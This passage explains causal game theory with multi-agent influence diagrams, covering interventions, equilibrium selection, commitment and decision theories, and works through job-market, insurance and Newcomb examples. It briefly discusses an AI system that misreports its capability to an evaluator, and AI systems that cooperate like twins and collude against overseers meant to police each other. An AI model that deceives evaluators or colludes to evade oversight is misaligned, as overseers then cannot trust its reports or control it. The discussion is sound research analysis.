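The first "yes" in the table means that a worker's policy can depend on how many others share her temperament, even though she knows her own. Only the second condition holds here. For a best responder, the probability of an observation matters only if it is zero, because she can then plan to do anything in that situation without lowering her expected utility. If there are no hard workers, any plan for what a hard worker would do is a best response. For an agent who satisfices, the exact probability matters as well. If one applicant in twenty lacks a degree and half of those are hard-working, a firm that rejects them all loses only 1/20 in expected utility, which is good enough when ε is 1/10.

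Koller and Milch's original test, which covered only decision rules, uses only the first condition. It suits agents who plan sensibly even for situations that never arise. Hammond and colleagues' earlier conference paper, *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021), extended the test to the distributions of chance and utility variables. That version also removes the arrow from the share of hard workers to the worker's rule, leaving five arrows. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) still uses the original idea to find which decisions have to be solved together, in its case for a single agent with several decisions.

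If the test removes an arrow, the mechanism is irrelevant whatever numbers the modeller puts into the game. An arrow that stays is a weaker finding, because it means only that the mechanism matters for at least some numbers. In the first town, for example, raising the share of hard workers from 1/2 to 3/5 doesn't change the firm's best response, because the firm already hires everybody.

For causal questions, the arrows show which agents might react to a change and which can't have a direct reason to. For example, a lottery for university places replaces the worker's decision rule. If the firm hears about the lottery in time, it may change its own rule in response, and the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's represents this effect.

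Even with the new arrows, the earlier result that temperament and hiring are independent given university still holds within each town. Temperament and hiring become correlated if a researcher pools workers from both towns. Suppose the towns are the same size and none of the workers has a degree. Half of those with jobs are hard-working, compared with a quarter of those without. The correlation comes from the path temperament ← share → firm's rule → hiring, which is blocked within one town because the share and the firm's rule are fixed there.

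### Agents with different beliefs about the game

The arrow from the share of hard workers to the firm's rule rests on the assumption that the firm knows the share. If the firm in the first town wrongly believes that only a quarter of workers are hard-working, its rule depends on that belief instead, and it will turn everyone away. Hammond and colleagues assume that all the agents know the parameters of the game and have a common prior. They acknowledge that one could relax this, but do not do so.

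Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) develop a version without the assumption in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (multi-agent influence diagrams). In their example, a human is testing whether an AI system is honest about its capabilities, but the system believes that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities. The system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system knows its capability and reports "high" or "low". The human sees both the true capability and the report, then decides whether to deploy the system. The system gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying.

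The system believes that they are playing a different game, in which the human sees only the report, gains 1 by deploying a system with low capability, and loses 5 by deploying one with high capability. It also believes that the human shares this belief.

In the real game, one equilibrium is for the system to be honest and for the human to deploy it only if it is honest. In the imagined game, one equilibrium is for the system always to report "low" and for the human to deploy it whenever it does, since the human's expected utility from deploying would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If the system acts on its beliefs, it hides a high capability, and the human sees the lie and refuses to deploy it. That combination of policies is not a Nash equilibrium of either game.

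Foxabbott and colleagues model this with a set of subjective games. Each game consists of an influence diagram and, for each agent, a probability distribution over the games in the set. This example needs only two. The first game has the real diagram, and in it the human is certain of the first game while the AI system is certain of the second. The second game has the imagined diagram, and in it both agents are certain of the second game. These distributions also determine what each agent believes about the other's beliefs, to any depth.

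The human and the AI system in this example could not have reached their beliefs by starting from a common prior and then learning different things, which is how game theorists usually model differences in belief. The AI system assigns probability zero to the real situation in both games, so a common prior would have to do the same, yet the human is certain of it.

Nash equilibria still exist in these models under fairly mild conditions, but Foxabbott and colleagues argue that they allow too much. The human is certain that the imagined game is not the real one, so the human's best response can include any behaviour in that game, even deploying at random. The AI system would then have to expect random behaviour from a human it considers rational.

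Their alternative limits the number of layers of belief and works up from the deepest. Suppose the AI system thinks that the human expects an honest report. It concludes that the human will deploy it if the report is "low", so it always reports "low". The human anticipates this and deploys the system only when the report is true. The system's expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the human's is 0.9. Both would get 1 if the system understood the test and was honest.

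This solution fits the story better than the Nash equilibria do, but it can depend on what the modeller assumes the agents believe at the deepest layer. There is also no single graph for the whole structure, so the relevance test can only be applied to the individual diagrams.

### Assuming how agents choose

Hammond and colleagues assume the rationality relations rather than estimating them from behaviour. This matters because different relations can fit the same data. For example, a firm in the first town that hires everyone out of habit would have the same records as a best-responding firm. If the share of hard workers then fell to a quarter and everyone knew it, the best-responding firm would stop hiring, while the habitual firm would keep hiring and lose an average of 3/4 per applicant.

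In the mechanised graph, the firm that hires out of habit has no arrows into its decision rule. An observer who has only seen the town when half its workers are hard workers can't tell whether the graph should include such arrows. She would need to see what the firm does when another mechanism changes. Methods for finding agents from data use the same idea.

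## Interventions that agents can and cannot respond to

A firm can respond to a university lottery only if it knows about the lottery. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention pre-policy if agents can take it into account when choosing their policies, and post-policy if they cannot.

A post-policy intervention acts on an ordinary variable, such as whether a worker goes to university. To find its effect, an analyst solves the original game and then changes the variable in each equilibrium. A pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism variable, such as the worker's decision rule, so the analyst changes the game first and then solves it. Either way, the answer is a set with one entry for each rational outcome, as with predictions.

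In the mechanised graph, setting a worker's university attendance removes the arrows into the university variable. No arrow runs from an ordinary variable to a mechanism variable, so the change can't affect the firm's rule. Setting the worker's decision rule removes the arrows into that rule but keeps the arrow from it to the firm's rule, so the firm can still adjust its rule in response.

A post-policy intervention keeps policies fixed, but actions can still change. For example, a firm's policy might be to hire graduates and reject everyone else. If the government secretly sends a worker to university, the firm will hire her instead of rejecting her.

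Hammond and colleagues distinguish pre-policy from post-policy interventions by what agents know when they decide, not by when the intervention happens, as the names might suggest. Suppose the firm sets its hiring policy in March. If the government draws lots in January and keeps this secret, the lottery is a post-policy intervention for the firm. If the government announces in January that it will draw lots in September, the lottery is a pre-policy intervention, even though nobody's attendance changes until after March.

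### Two interventions in the job market

Suppose the government forces the worker to go to university and the firm doesn't find out. She is still equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, so university costs her 3/2 on average. The firm follows its old policy, which hires graduates with some probability q. In the equilibria where nobody goes to university, q can be any number from 0 to 1, because the firm never meets a graduate, and her expected payoff is 5q − 3/2. In the other two families of equilibria, the firm hires every graduate, so her expected payoff is 5 − 3/2 = 7/2.

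The full answer is therefore the interval from −3/2 to 7/2. Hammond and colleagues write it as {−3/2, 7/2}, which contains only the two endpoints, although their list of equilibria includes every q from 0 to 1.

Forcing the worker to go to university also differs from observing that she goes. In the equilibrium where only some of the hard workers go, a worker observed at university has an expected payoff of 4. If the government forces a worker to go, she may be lazy, so her expected payoff is only 7/2.

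If the firm knows that everyone has to go to university, it expects half of all graduates to be hard-working and hires every graduate. The worker's expected payoff is then 7/2.

Now suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, whatever their temperament. If the firm knows this, a degree tells it nothing, so it hires everybody. The worker is certain of a job and pays the cost of university half the time:

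5 − 1/2 × 3/2 = 17/4

If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it still hires a graduate with probability a and a non-graduate with probability b. The worker's expected payoff is then 5(a + b)/2 − 3/4. The table gives her expected payoff in each case.

| Equilibrium before the change | No change | Everyone forced to go | Lottery for half the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes, firm unaware of change | 5 | −3/2 to 7/2 | 7/4 to 17/4 |
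| Half of hard workers go, firm unaware | 4 | 7/2 | 15/4 |
| Everyone goes, firm unaware | 7/2 | 7/2 | 7/4 to 13/4 |
| Any of these, firm aware | – | 7/2 | 17/4 |

A secret lottery makes the worker worse off in all three families. It could never make her better off, because in a Nash equilibrium her old rule is already a best response to the firm's policy. A lottery that the firm knows about can help her, because the firm changes its policy in response. She gains 1/4 if half of the hard workers used to go and 3/4 if everyone did, but loses 3/4 if nobody did. Economists call the objection to predicting such effects from old behaviour the Lucas critique.

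The firm also does worse if it doesn't know about the lottery. In the middle equilibrium it turns away a fifth of non-graduates, which was harmless when only a third of non-graduates were hard-working. Under the lottery half of them are, and the firm's expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 2/5.

Hammond and colleagues remark that with a single agent, changing a variable's distribution is essentially the same as changing the mechanism behind it. This is right for changes to the agent's own decision, but too strong for changes to her surroundings. Suppose a shopkeeper must stock either umbrellas or sunglasses without seeing a forecast, and the chance of rain rises from 1/10 to 9/10. She stocks umbrellas if she knows about the change, but otherwise she still stocks sunglasses, which will probably be the wrong choice.

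### Changes that only some agents see

Fox gives the example of a supply chain in which one company's production breaks down. The effect on the whole chain depends on how the other companies adapt, which depends on which of them know about the breakdown. In the job market, the worker might have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has new hiring quotas that the worker doesn't know about. Each change is pre-policy for the agent who knows about it and post-policy for the other.

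Mishra and colleagues therefore define visibility separately for each agent. An intervention is visible to an agent if she has an opportunity to adapt her policy to it. They build all interventions from four primitive operations:

- Replace the distribution of an ordinary variable, for example by forcing a worker to go to university.
- Replace the value of a mechanism variable, or the rationality relation behind a decision rule. A lottery that the firm knows about sets the worker's rule in this way.
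- Add an ordinary variable, such as an aptitude test whose result the firm sees.
- Remove an ordinary variable, for example by abolishing the university.

Mishra and colleagues prove that these four operations are sound, meaning that each one turns a causal game and its rationality relations into another valid set of distributions and relations. They also prove that the operations are complete, meaning that any intervention can be produced by some sequence of them. To prove completeness, they add every variable of the new game, remove every variable of the old one, and attach the new rationality relations. Rebuilding the whole game is rarely a practical way to describe a small change, however. The first operation isn't strictly necessary, since removing a variable and adding a new version of it has the same effect, but Mishra and colleagues include it for convenience.

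Changing an ordinary variable can also affect which mechanisms matter to which agents, so the modeller must then repeat the relevance test. Suppose a law hides degrees from the firm, and both sides know this. The law removes the arrow from university to hiring. The worker's rule then has no bearing on the firm's choice, so the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's rule disappears too, which breaks the loop. The firm expects half of its applicants to be hard-working and hires every applicant. The worker has no reason to go to university and gets 5. This is the only outcome, whereas the game had three families of equilibria before the law.

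### Calculating the result

A second theorem covers any set of interventions, of which each agent may see all, some or none. It shows that the analyst can arrange primitive operations into a sequence of stages so that each agent sees exactly the game at one of the stages. The proof starts with the changes that everybody sees, then takes the agents one at a time, undoing the previous agent's private changes and making the next agent's. The stages are steps in a calculation and need not match the order of real events.

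The algorithm of Mishra and colleagues uses these stages as follows:

1. Put agents who see the same changes into one group, and put the groups in order.
2. Change the game into the one that the first group sees.
3. Find the rational outcomes of that game and pick one at random. Fix the policies of the first group's members, and discard the rest of the outcome.
4. Change the game into the one that the next group sees, and solve it again with the earlier groups' policies fixed. Fix this group's policies, and continue until every group has chosen.
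5. Put the game into its actual state, including any changes that nobody saw, and calculate the answer.

The algorithm skips any agent whose decision or rule an intervention has already set. The printed version sets each group's policies before making the changes for that stage, so the group would choose one stage too early. The theorem and the paper's examples require the order given here, in which the changes come first.

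The procedure gives the pre-policy answer if all agents see every change, and the post-policy answer if none of them sees any. But each run picks one rational outcome at random and gives the answer only for that outcome, whereas the definition requires the answer for every rational outcome. If the government secretly forces the worker to go to university, for example, a single run might return 7/2 even though −3/2 is also possible.

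The algorithm picks an equilibrium "uniformly", which has no single meaning when there are infinitely many. An analyst could first choose among the three families with equal probability, or spread the probability over the firm's hiring chances in some other way, and the two methods would make different answers more likely. To get the full set of answers, she has to follow every equilibrium through every stage. In *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026), the modeller instead specifies a rule for selecting an equilibrium as part of the game, together with the information that the players have.

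### A reward that only Alice sees

Mishra and colleagues apply their method to a prisoner's dilemma, where a reward that only one player sees lowers the expected total payoff from −4 to −4.5. The following payoffs, with Alice's listed first, reproduce both totals.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Alice defects | 0, −5 | −2, −2 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, and the total is −4.

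Suppose someone offers each player an extra 4 if both cooperate. Mutual cooperation would then give each of them 3, and neither would gain by defecting alone. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who cooperated alone would get −5. In a third equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability 1/2.

Suppose that only Alice sees the offer, and that the algorithm processes her first. It solves the game with the reward and picks one of the three equilibria at random. Alice always cooperates in one, never in another and half the time in the third, so she cooperates with probability 1/2. The algorithm then withdraws the reward, because Bob doesn't see it, and Bob defects. The total is −5 if Alice cooperates and −4 if she defects, so the expected total is −4.5. Nobody would ever collect the reward, so whether the offer was genuine doesn't affect the total.

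The result changes if the algorithm starts with Bob. He sees the original game and defects. The algorithm then adds the reward and lets Alice respond to Bob's policy, which is now fixed. She can't earn the reward if only she cooperates, so she defects too, and the total stays at −4.

Both orders satisfy the theorem, since each player chooses in the game that he or she sees. They differ in what Alice believes about Bob. If she goes first, she plans as if Bob also knew about the reward, whereas if she goes second, she in effect knows that he will defect. Listing the interventions visible to each agent doesn't determine which order is right, because it leaves out what the agents believe about each other's information. The subjective games of Foxabbott and colleagues include such beliefs, but this makes the model more complicated.

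### Commitment

An agent can sometimes gain by giving up its freedom to choose. Mishra and colleagues model this as an intervention on the decision rule of one agent, the leader, that the other agent, the follower, can see. Their example has these payoffs, the leader's first:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

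Without commitment, the leader plays top, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is left, so the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If the leader commits to bottom and the follower knows it, the follower switches to right, and their payoffs rise to 3 and 2.

The leader gains only if the follower knows about the commitment. If the leader commits to bottom in private, the follower still plays left and the leader gets only 1. (Mishra and colleagues print 2 here, which doesn't match their payoff table.) The commitment also has to be binding, because once the follower has settled on right, the leader would rather play top and get 4. Secretly breaking the commitment then would be a post-policy intervention, and it would leave the follower with 0.

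The leader can do better still by committing to a random choice. Suppose it commits to playing bottom with probability p. The follower then expects 1 − p from left and 2p from right, so it prefers right if p is above 1/3. In that case the leader expects 4(1 − p) + 3p = 4 − p, which is 3.6 when p = 2/5. At exactly 1/3 the follower is indifferent, and the leader's expected payoff can be anything from 5/3 to 11/3.

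This shows again that knowing a policy is different from moving later. If the leader moved first and the follower saw its action, the leader would play bottom and get 3. The leader can get 3.6 only if the follower knows the probabilities but not the action.

A designer can use the same idea to steer a group through one of its members. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its motivating example is autonomous vehicles merging onto a motorway. Instructing every vehicle at once would be impractical, but telling one to yield might be enough for the others to coordinate around it.

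Liu and colleagues' method adds a new variable with an arrow into the chosen agent's decision. The variable carries guidance based on what that agent observes and on a second goal beyond the task that all the agents share. The designer trains this guidance to maximise the sum of the payoffs from the shared task and the second goal. Among equilibria that are equally good for the shared task, the aim is to reach one that also meets the second goal. In the diagrams they analyse, the intervention also removes the loop between the agents' decision rules, so agents who learn separately are less likely to adopt incompatible policies. They report that the method worked in simulated particle environments and in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

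### Choosing an action or choosing a policy

An agent that can't commit to a policy in advance could still work out which policy it would have committed to and follow it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use the graph to restate the dispute as whether an agent weighing an option should imagine an intervention on its action or on its decision rule.

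The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

In the mechanised graph, the agent's decision rule affects both its action and the mechanism behind the prediction. The action and the prediction together determine the payoff. Causal decision theory evaluates an option by intervening on the action, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the action. The prediction then doesn't depend on what the agent does, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. The agent is treating its choice as a post-policy intervention that the predictor could not have foreseen. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) also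 describes the theory as intervening on the action's node in the graph, and argues that this is unsatisfactory even when the agent has a good graph of its environment.

An agent that intervenes on its rule gets a different answer, because the rule also affects the prediction. A rule of taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. A rule of taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. The predictor's position is similar to that of the follower who sees the leader's commitment. Evidential decision theory gives the same two figures by conditioning on the action instead of intervening, since the action is evidence about the rule and so about the prediction.

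These two approaches lead to different choices if both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw the million. An evidential agent that sees the million learns nothing more about the contents from its own action, so it takes both boxes, as a causal agent does. The predictor usually foresees this, so such agents expect to win only $11,000. If they could commit in advance to taking one box whenever they saw the million, they would expect to win $990,010.

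MacDermott and colleagues show that an agent can match that result without a commitment only if it evaluates rules instead of actions and stops conditioning on what it has observed. They call such an agent updateless.

The graph also helps to show when a problem of this kind makes sense. If the prediction depends on the agent's rule, the graph has no loop and the problem is well defined. If the predictor instead tries to predict the action itself and shows the agent the result, the graph contains a loop, because the prediction both affects the action and depends on it. An agent could then make every prediction wrong by following the rule "take one box only if the million is missing".

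In a third problem, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code. Under ordinary physical causation, an intervention on the agent's rule doesn't change the twin's rule, so the agent should defect. Functional decision theory recommends cooperation because it uses a logical notion of causation, in which an intervention on the rule that the shared code produces changes that rule wherever the code runs. The table compares five of the six theories that MacDermott and colleagues distinguish.

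| How the agent evaluates an option | Newcomb | Both boxes transparent | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on its action (evidential) | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Intervenes on its action (causal) | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Conditions on its rule (updateless evidential) | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Intervenes on its rule, physical causation (updateless causal) | one box | one box | defect |
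| Intervenes on its rule, logical causation (functional) | one box | one box | cooperate |

People rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but developers can copy an AI system, and other agents may be able to inspect its code. MacDermott and colleagues point out that some AI safety proposals rely on several systems to police each other, in the hope that mutual defection will keep them honest. Systems that reason like the cooperating agents in the table might instead collude against their overseers.

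MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a practical weakness in functional decision theory, which is that nobody has yet worked out, even in principle, how to measure what would happen if a piece of code produced a different decision rule everywhere at once. A researcher can estimate the effect of an action by assigning actions at random, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignment, and can do the same with decision rules. They suggest that conditioning on the rule is probably an adequate substitute for changing the code's output. It needs only observational data, and it seems to give different advice only in problems that philosophers already suspect are badly defined.

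## Causal questions in games with several equilibria or none

A causal question about a game can have a different answer in each equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues describe such a question as a formula in which the policy profile is a free variable. The formula has no value until someone specifies a profile or a way to treat all the candidate profiles together. The payoffs and rationality relations narrow down the candidates, but which of the remaining profiles the agents play may depend on custom, a public announcement or accident. Economists call this equilibrium selection, and a causal game does not model it.

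The problem arises twice when the question is about the effect of a change that agents know about, because the old game and the new game each have their own equilibria. The effect is the difference between an outcome of the old game and an outcome of the new one.

### A town where everyone works hard

Mishra and colleagues move the job-market game to "EffortVille", where every worker is hard-working and both sides know it. The firm now gets 3 from hiring any applicant and −1 from rejecting her, so it hires everyone it meets. If some workers went to university and others didn't, the firm would hire both groups, and the graduates would have lost 1 without improving their chances of being hired. In equilibrium, therefore, either all workers go to university or none do.

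If nobody goes to university, the firm can have any policy towards graduates, and the worker gets 5. If everybody goes, she gets 5 − 1 = 4. This is an equilibrium only if a degree is worth its cost, so the probability b that the firm hires a non-graduate must satisfy 5(1 − b) ≥ 1, or b ≤ 4/5. Mishra and colleagues list these equilibria the other way round, with a payoff of 5 when everybody goes and 4 when nobody does. Exchanging "goes" and "stays away" throughout their list corrects this.

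The worker's expected payoff was 5, 4 or 7/2 before the change. The effect on it depends on both equilibria:

| Before the change | Afterwards nobody goes (5) | Afterwards everybody goes (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes (5) | 0 | −1 |
| Half of hard workers go (4) | +1 | 0 |
| Everybody goes (7/2) | +3/2 | +1/2 |

The effect lies between −1 and +3/2, so the game doesn't even determine its sign. The worker loses only if a town where nobody went to university turns into one where everybody does.

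The same change has a clearer effect on other things. The firm's expected payoff was 1/2 in every old equilibrium and is 3 in every new one, so it gains exactly 5/2. The probability that the firm hires the worker is now 1. It was already 1 in two of the old families of equilibria. In the middle one, a quarter of workers had degrees and the firm hired them all, along with four fifths of the rest:

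1/4 + 3/4 × 4/5 = 17/20

Mishra and colleagues give the hiring probability as 9/10, but that figure applies only to hard workers (1/2 + 1/2 × 4/5). A lazy worker's probability was 4/5, and the average of the two is 17/20. The hiring probability therefore rises by 3/20 or stays the same.

If every worker became hard-working and both sides kept their old equilibrium policies, each old payoff would lead to exactly one new payoff, and the effects would be 0, 0 and +1/2. The possible loss arises only because agents choose their policies again.

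### All, some or a range

An analyst can avoid the selection problem by making only claims that hold in every equilibrium, such as "The firm hires every applicant in EffortVille", which is true whatever the town's customs. But a single far-fetched equilibrium is enough to refute such a claim. Claims that something happens in at least one equilibrium are too easy to establish, because one far-fetched equilibrium is enough. For example, it is true both that the change could help the worker and that it could hurt her.

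Mishra and colleagues propose a strict test for a designer who wants to raise the hiring probability. The lowest probability in the new game must be at least the highest in the old one. EffortVille passes because both values are 1. Leaving the game alone fails because the old game's lowest value, 17/20, is below its highest, 1. So a change can fail the test without doing harm. The result also depends on which policies the modeller allows. If agents can't randomise, the middle equilibrium disappears and leaving the game alone passes.

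Bounds keep more information. A government can see from a range of −1 to +3/2 how bad the outcome could be, though not how likely that is. But the bounds can be wrong if the analyst misses an equilibrium. An analyst who overlooked the new equilibrium in which everybody goes to university would report a range of 0 to +3/2 and wrongly conclude that the change can't hurt the worker.

### Putting probabilities on equilibria

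A prior over equilibria combines the effects under different equilibria into one expected effect. Hammond and colleagues do this in a simplified model of British home insurance with two insurers, the first of which has 60% of the customers. Switching insurer costs a customer £38. If they would save more than that, 72% of customers will switch, while the rest never switch. Each insurer charges its existing customers £38 more than its rival would, so the willing switchers are indifferent. The share of customers who switch is 0% if none of the willing switchers move, 28.8% if only those at the second insurer do, 43.2% if only those at the first do, and 72% if those at both do.

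A regulator then proposes to ban insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. Under the ban, the second insurer's customers no longer have any reason to move, while the first insurer's customers who are willing to switch are still indifferent, so the share of customers who switch is either 0% or 43.2%. Hammond and colleagues give each equilibrium equal probability and find that average switching falls from 36% to 21.6%. They take this to confirm the regulator's prediction that fewer customers would switch.

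The confirmation depends on the prior. Without it, the change could be anything from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 43.2. A milder assumption, that the first insurer's customers behave the same way before and after the ban, would work almost as well, because switching would then either fall by 28.8 points or stay the same.

An estimate that gives equilibria equal probability also depends on how the analyst counts them. With equal weights on the families of equilibria in the job market, the worker's average payoff rises from 25/6 to 9/2 when everyone becomes hard-working, a gain of 1/3. If the analyst instead gives equal weight to each equilibrium without randomisation, "nobody goes" counts twice in each game, because the firm may plan either to hire or to reject the graduates it never meets. The average then rises from 9/2 to 14/3, a gain of 1/6, which is half the earlier estimate.

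### Ruling equilibria out

A stricter rationality relation shortens the list because it rests on stronger assumptions about how agents reason. Hammond and colleagues adapt two such refinements, both introduced by the economist Reinhard Selten, to influence diagrams.

A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium allows for mistakes by agents. It is a policy profile that is the limit of equilibria of games in which every agent must take every available action with at least some tiny probability, as those probabilities shrink to zero. In EffortVille, such mistakes would keep a few workers out of university. The firm would hire these non-graduates because all of them are hard-working. Workers would then gain nothing from a degree, so the equilibrium in which everybody goes to university disappears, leaving only the payoff of 5.

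All three payoffs in the original game survive the refinement. When everybody in that game goes to university, lazy workers might miss it by accident more often than hard workers do, and a firm that expects this benefits from rejecting non-graduates. The effect of the change is then 0, +1 or +3/2, so it can't make the worker worse off. But this conclusion depends on how the firm would treat people it never meets. If the firm screens out non-graduates by habit, the refinement has discarded the equilibrium that the town is in.

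The other refinement, subgame perfection, requires agents to play best responses in every part of the game that can stand alone. It removes nothing in the job market, which has no smaller part of this kind. It does more in Hammond and colleagues' example of two warehouse robots. Robot one fetches orders, either quickly, which risks breaking things, or slowly. Robot two sees how fast robot one is moving and decides whether to patrol. A patrol repairs any damage, but half the time it gets in robot one's way. Their expected payoffs, robot one's first, are:

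| | Robot two patrols | Robot two doesn't patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Robot one moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Robot one moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

In one Nash equilibrium, robot two always patrols and robot one moves quickly. But patrolling after a slow move would lower robot two's payoff by 1, so subgame perfection rules this plan out and requires robot two to patrol only after a quick move. Robot one then gets 2 at either speed, so subgame perfection doesn't determine how fast it moves. If robot two might make mistakes, however, robot one moves quickly, because it gains 2 if robot two wrongly fails to patrol after a quick move, but loses 1 if robot two needlessly patrols after a slow one.

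### Games without an equilibrium

Some games, such as the coin game in which Bob forgets what he submitted, have no Nash equilibrium to report. Hammond and colleagues prove this for a similar game. As a story, a courier books either the north or the south road in the morning. In the evening she has to pick a road again, having forgotten which one she booked. If her choices differ, she gets −2. Otherwise she gets 1 if she avoids a thief, who waits on one of the roads, and −1 if he catches her. He gets 1 for catching her, −1 if she escapes and 0 if her choices differ. (The −2 is from the original example, and the other payoffs fit its argument.)

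Causal games use behavioural policies, in which an agent randomises separately at each decision. The courier therefore books north with probability p and drives north with probability q.

1. The thief can't always wait on the same road. The courier would book and take the other one, and he would want to move.
2. So the thief must randomise, which he is willing to do only if she is as likely to choose north twice as south twice. This means pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), or p + q = 1.
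3. Her choices then differ with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2. When they agree, she escapes as often as she is caught. Her expected payoff is therefore at most −2 × 1/2 = −1.
4. But she could get at least 0 by booking and taking whichever road the thief watches less. Her policy isn't a best response, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

An equilibrium would exist if the courier could toss one coin in the morning and use it for both choices, but causal games rule this out. She could instead keep the booking slip, which adds an arrow from the booking to the evening's choice. In equilibrium, she would then book each road with probability 1/2 and follow the slip. Hammond and colleagues state that a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies exists if the game has sufficient recall, meaning that no agent's own decision rules depend on one another in a loop. Without the slip,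 the courier's rules form such a loop, because the best booking depends on how she will drive and the best road depends on how she booked.

If a modeller insists on Nash equilibrium, the set of answers for the forgetful courier is empty because the game has no equilibrium. The claims "in every equilibrium the courier escapes" and "in every equilibrium the thief catches her" are then both vacuously true. A designer who took away her slip could truthfully report that the change meets the design target in every equilibrium, whatever that target is. A claim about every equilibrium is therefore informative only with a proof that at least one exists.

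Mishra and colleagues write that agents who play best responses always have a Nash equilibrium. This is true if each agent makes only one decision, but the courier example shows that it can fail when an agent makes more than one. The best-response relation applies to each decision rule separately, so some outcome always remains, but the agent may be able to improve on that outcome by changing both choices together, as with Bob.

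Refinements can also rule out every equilibrium, which leaves a causal question with no answer. Hammond and colleagues extend their example to a game that has no subgame perfect equilibrium, even if agents may base several decisions on the same coin toss. One agent would need to follow opposite rules in two parts of the game, but she can't tell which part she is in.

### When the direction of change is known

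In some games, we can predict the direction of an effect without knowing which equilibrium agents will play. Actions are strategic complements if an agent gains more from raising her own action when others raise theirs. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that games with strategic complements have a lowest and a highest equilibrium, and that neither falls when a change makes higher actions more attractive to everyone. Results of this kind are called monotone comparative statics.

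Suppose two neighbours each decide whether to install equipment that works best if both have it. Installing it alone gives −2, installing it together gives each of them 2, and not installing it gives 0. In the lowest equilibrium neither installs it, and in the highest both do. In a third equilibrium, between these two, each installs it with probability 1/2. A subsidy of 1 raises the payoffs from installing to −1 and 3 but leaves the lowest and highest equilibria unchanged. A subsidy of 3 makes installing worthwhile whatever the other neighbour does, so both install it in the only remaining equilibrium, which is now both the lowest and the highest.

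The theorem doesn't cover every equilibrium. Under the smaller subsidy, the probability of installing in the middle equilibrium falls from 1/2 to 1/4, because each neighbour is now indifferent when the other is less likely to install. It also doesn't rule out a switch from the highest equilibrium to the lowest. But if the pair start in an old equilibrium and repeatedly adjust to each other after the subsidy, installation can only rise. From the old middle equilibrium, for instance, both would now prefer to install.

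The job-market game isn't of this type. A degree becomes more valuable when more hard workers go to university, because the remaining non-graduates are lazier on average, and less valuable when more lazy workers go.

### Building the selection rule into the model

*Equilibrium Causal Games* builds the selection rule into the model, so an analyst can change a variable, a payoff function, the set of players or the rule itself, and then solve the system again. If the rule in the job-market game changes from selecting the worst equilibrium for the worker to selecting the best, her payoff rises from 7/2 to 5 with everything else unchanged.

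The rule isn't needed if there is only one equilibrium. The paper gives a sufficient condition for this, which is roughly that each round of mutual adjustment brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Suppose each of two firms raises its price by 1/2 for every 1 that its rival's price rises, and a tax directly adds 1 to the first firm's price. As the firms respond to each other, the total price increase approaches 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3 for the first firm and 2/3 for the second. The paper's matrix formula gives these totals for linear systems with any number of variables. It also covers some systems where repeated adjustment would diverge but the equations still have exactly one solution.

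For games with several equilibria, a second theorem lets an analyst follow one chosen equilibrium as the game changes, provided that it stays isolated from the others. The paper limits its results to games in which selection is stable. The theorem takes the chosen equilibrium as given, so someone still has to find out which one real agents would pick.

Even a single known equilibrium may reveal little about its causes. The paper proves that if the analyst can measure the variables only through unknown sensors, passively observing a stable linear system with two or more variables leaves their effects on one another completely undetermined. Under further conditions, intervening on all but one of the variables is enough to determine these effects if the remaining one directly affects all the others. Otherwise the analyst has to intervene on every variable. Estimation raises further problems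 when agents may switch equilibria.

The model also allows quantal response equilibria, in which agents choose better actions more often but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff), where a larger λ means fewer errors. With λ = 1, the job-market game has a single solution both before and after everyone becomes hard-working, and the worker's expected payoff rises from about 2.9 to about 4.6, a gain of roughly 1.8. This gain exceeds the earlier range's maximum of +3/2 because agents who make errors this often aren't playing any of the Nash equilibria. The single number depends on a different theory of behaviour and on the value of λ, and data would have to support both.

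### Steering agents towards one equilibrium

A designer with some control over the agents can try to choose the equilibrium instead of predicting it. In the job market, the firm could commit to hiring everyone without looking at degrees. Workers would then have no reason to go to university, and each would get 5. The firm would get 1/2, as it does in every equilibrium. Since the result is a Nash equilibrium, the firm would have no reason to go back on its commitment.

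Liu and colleagues develop this idea for learning programs that share a task, using the guidance to a single agent described earlier. They treat the group's equilibrium as a random variable, so the guidance has a causal effect on which equilibrium the group reaches.

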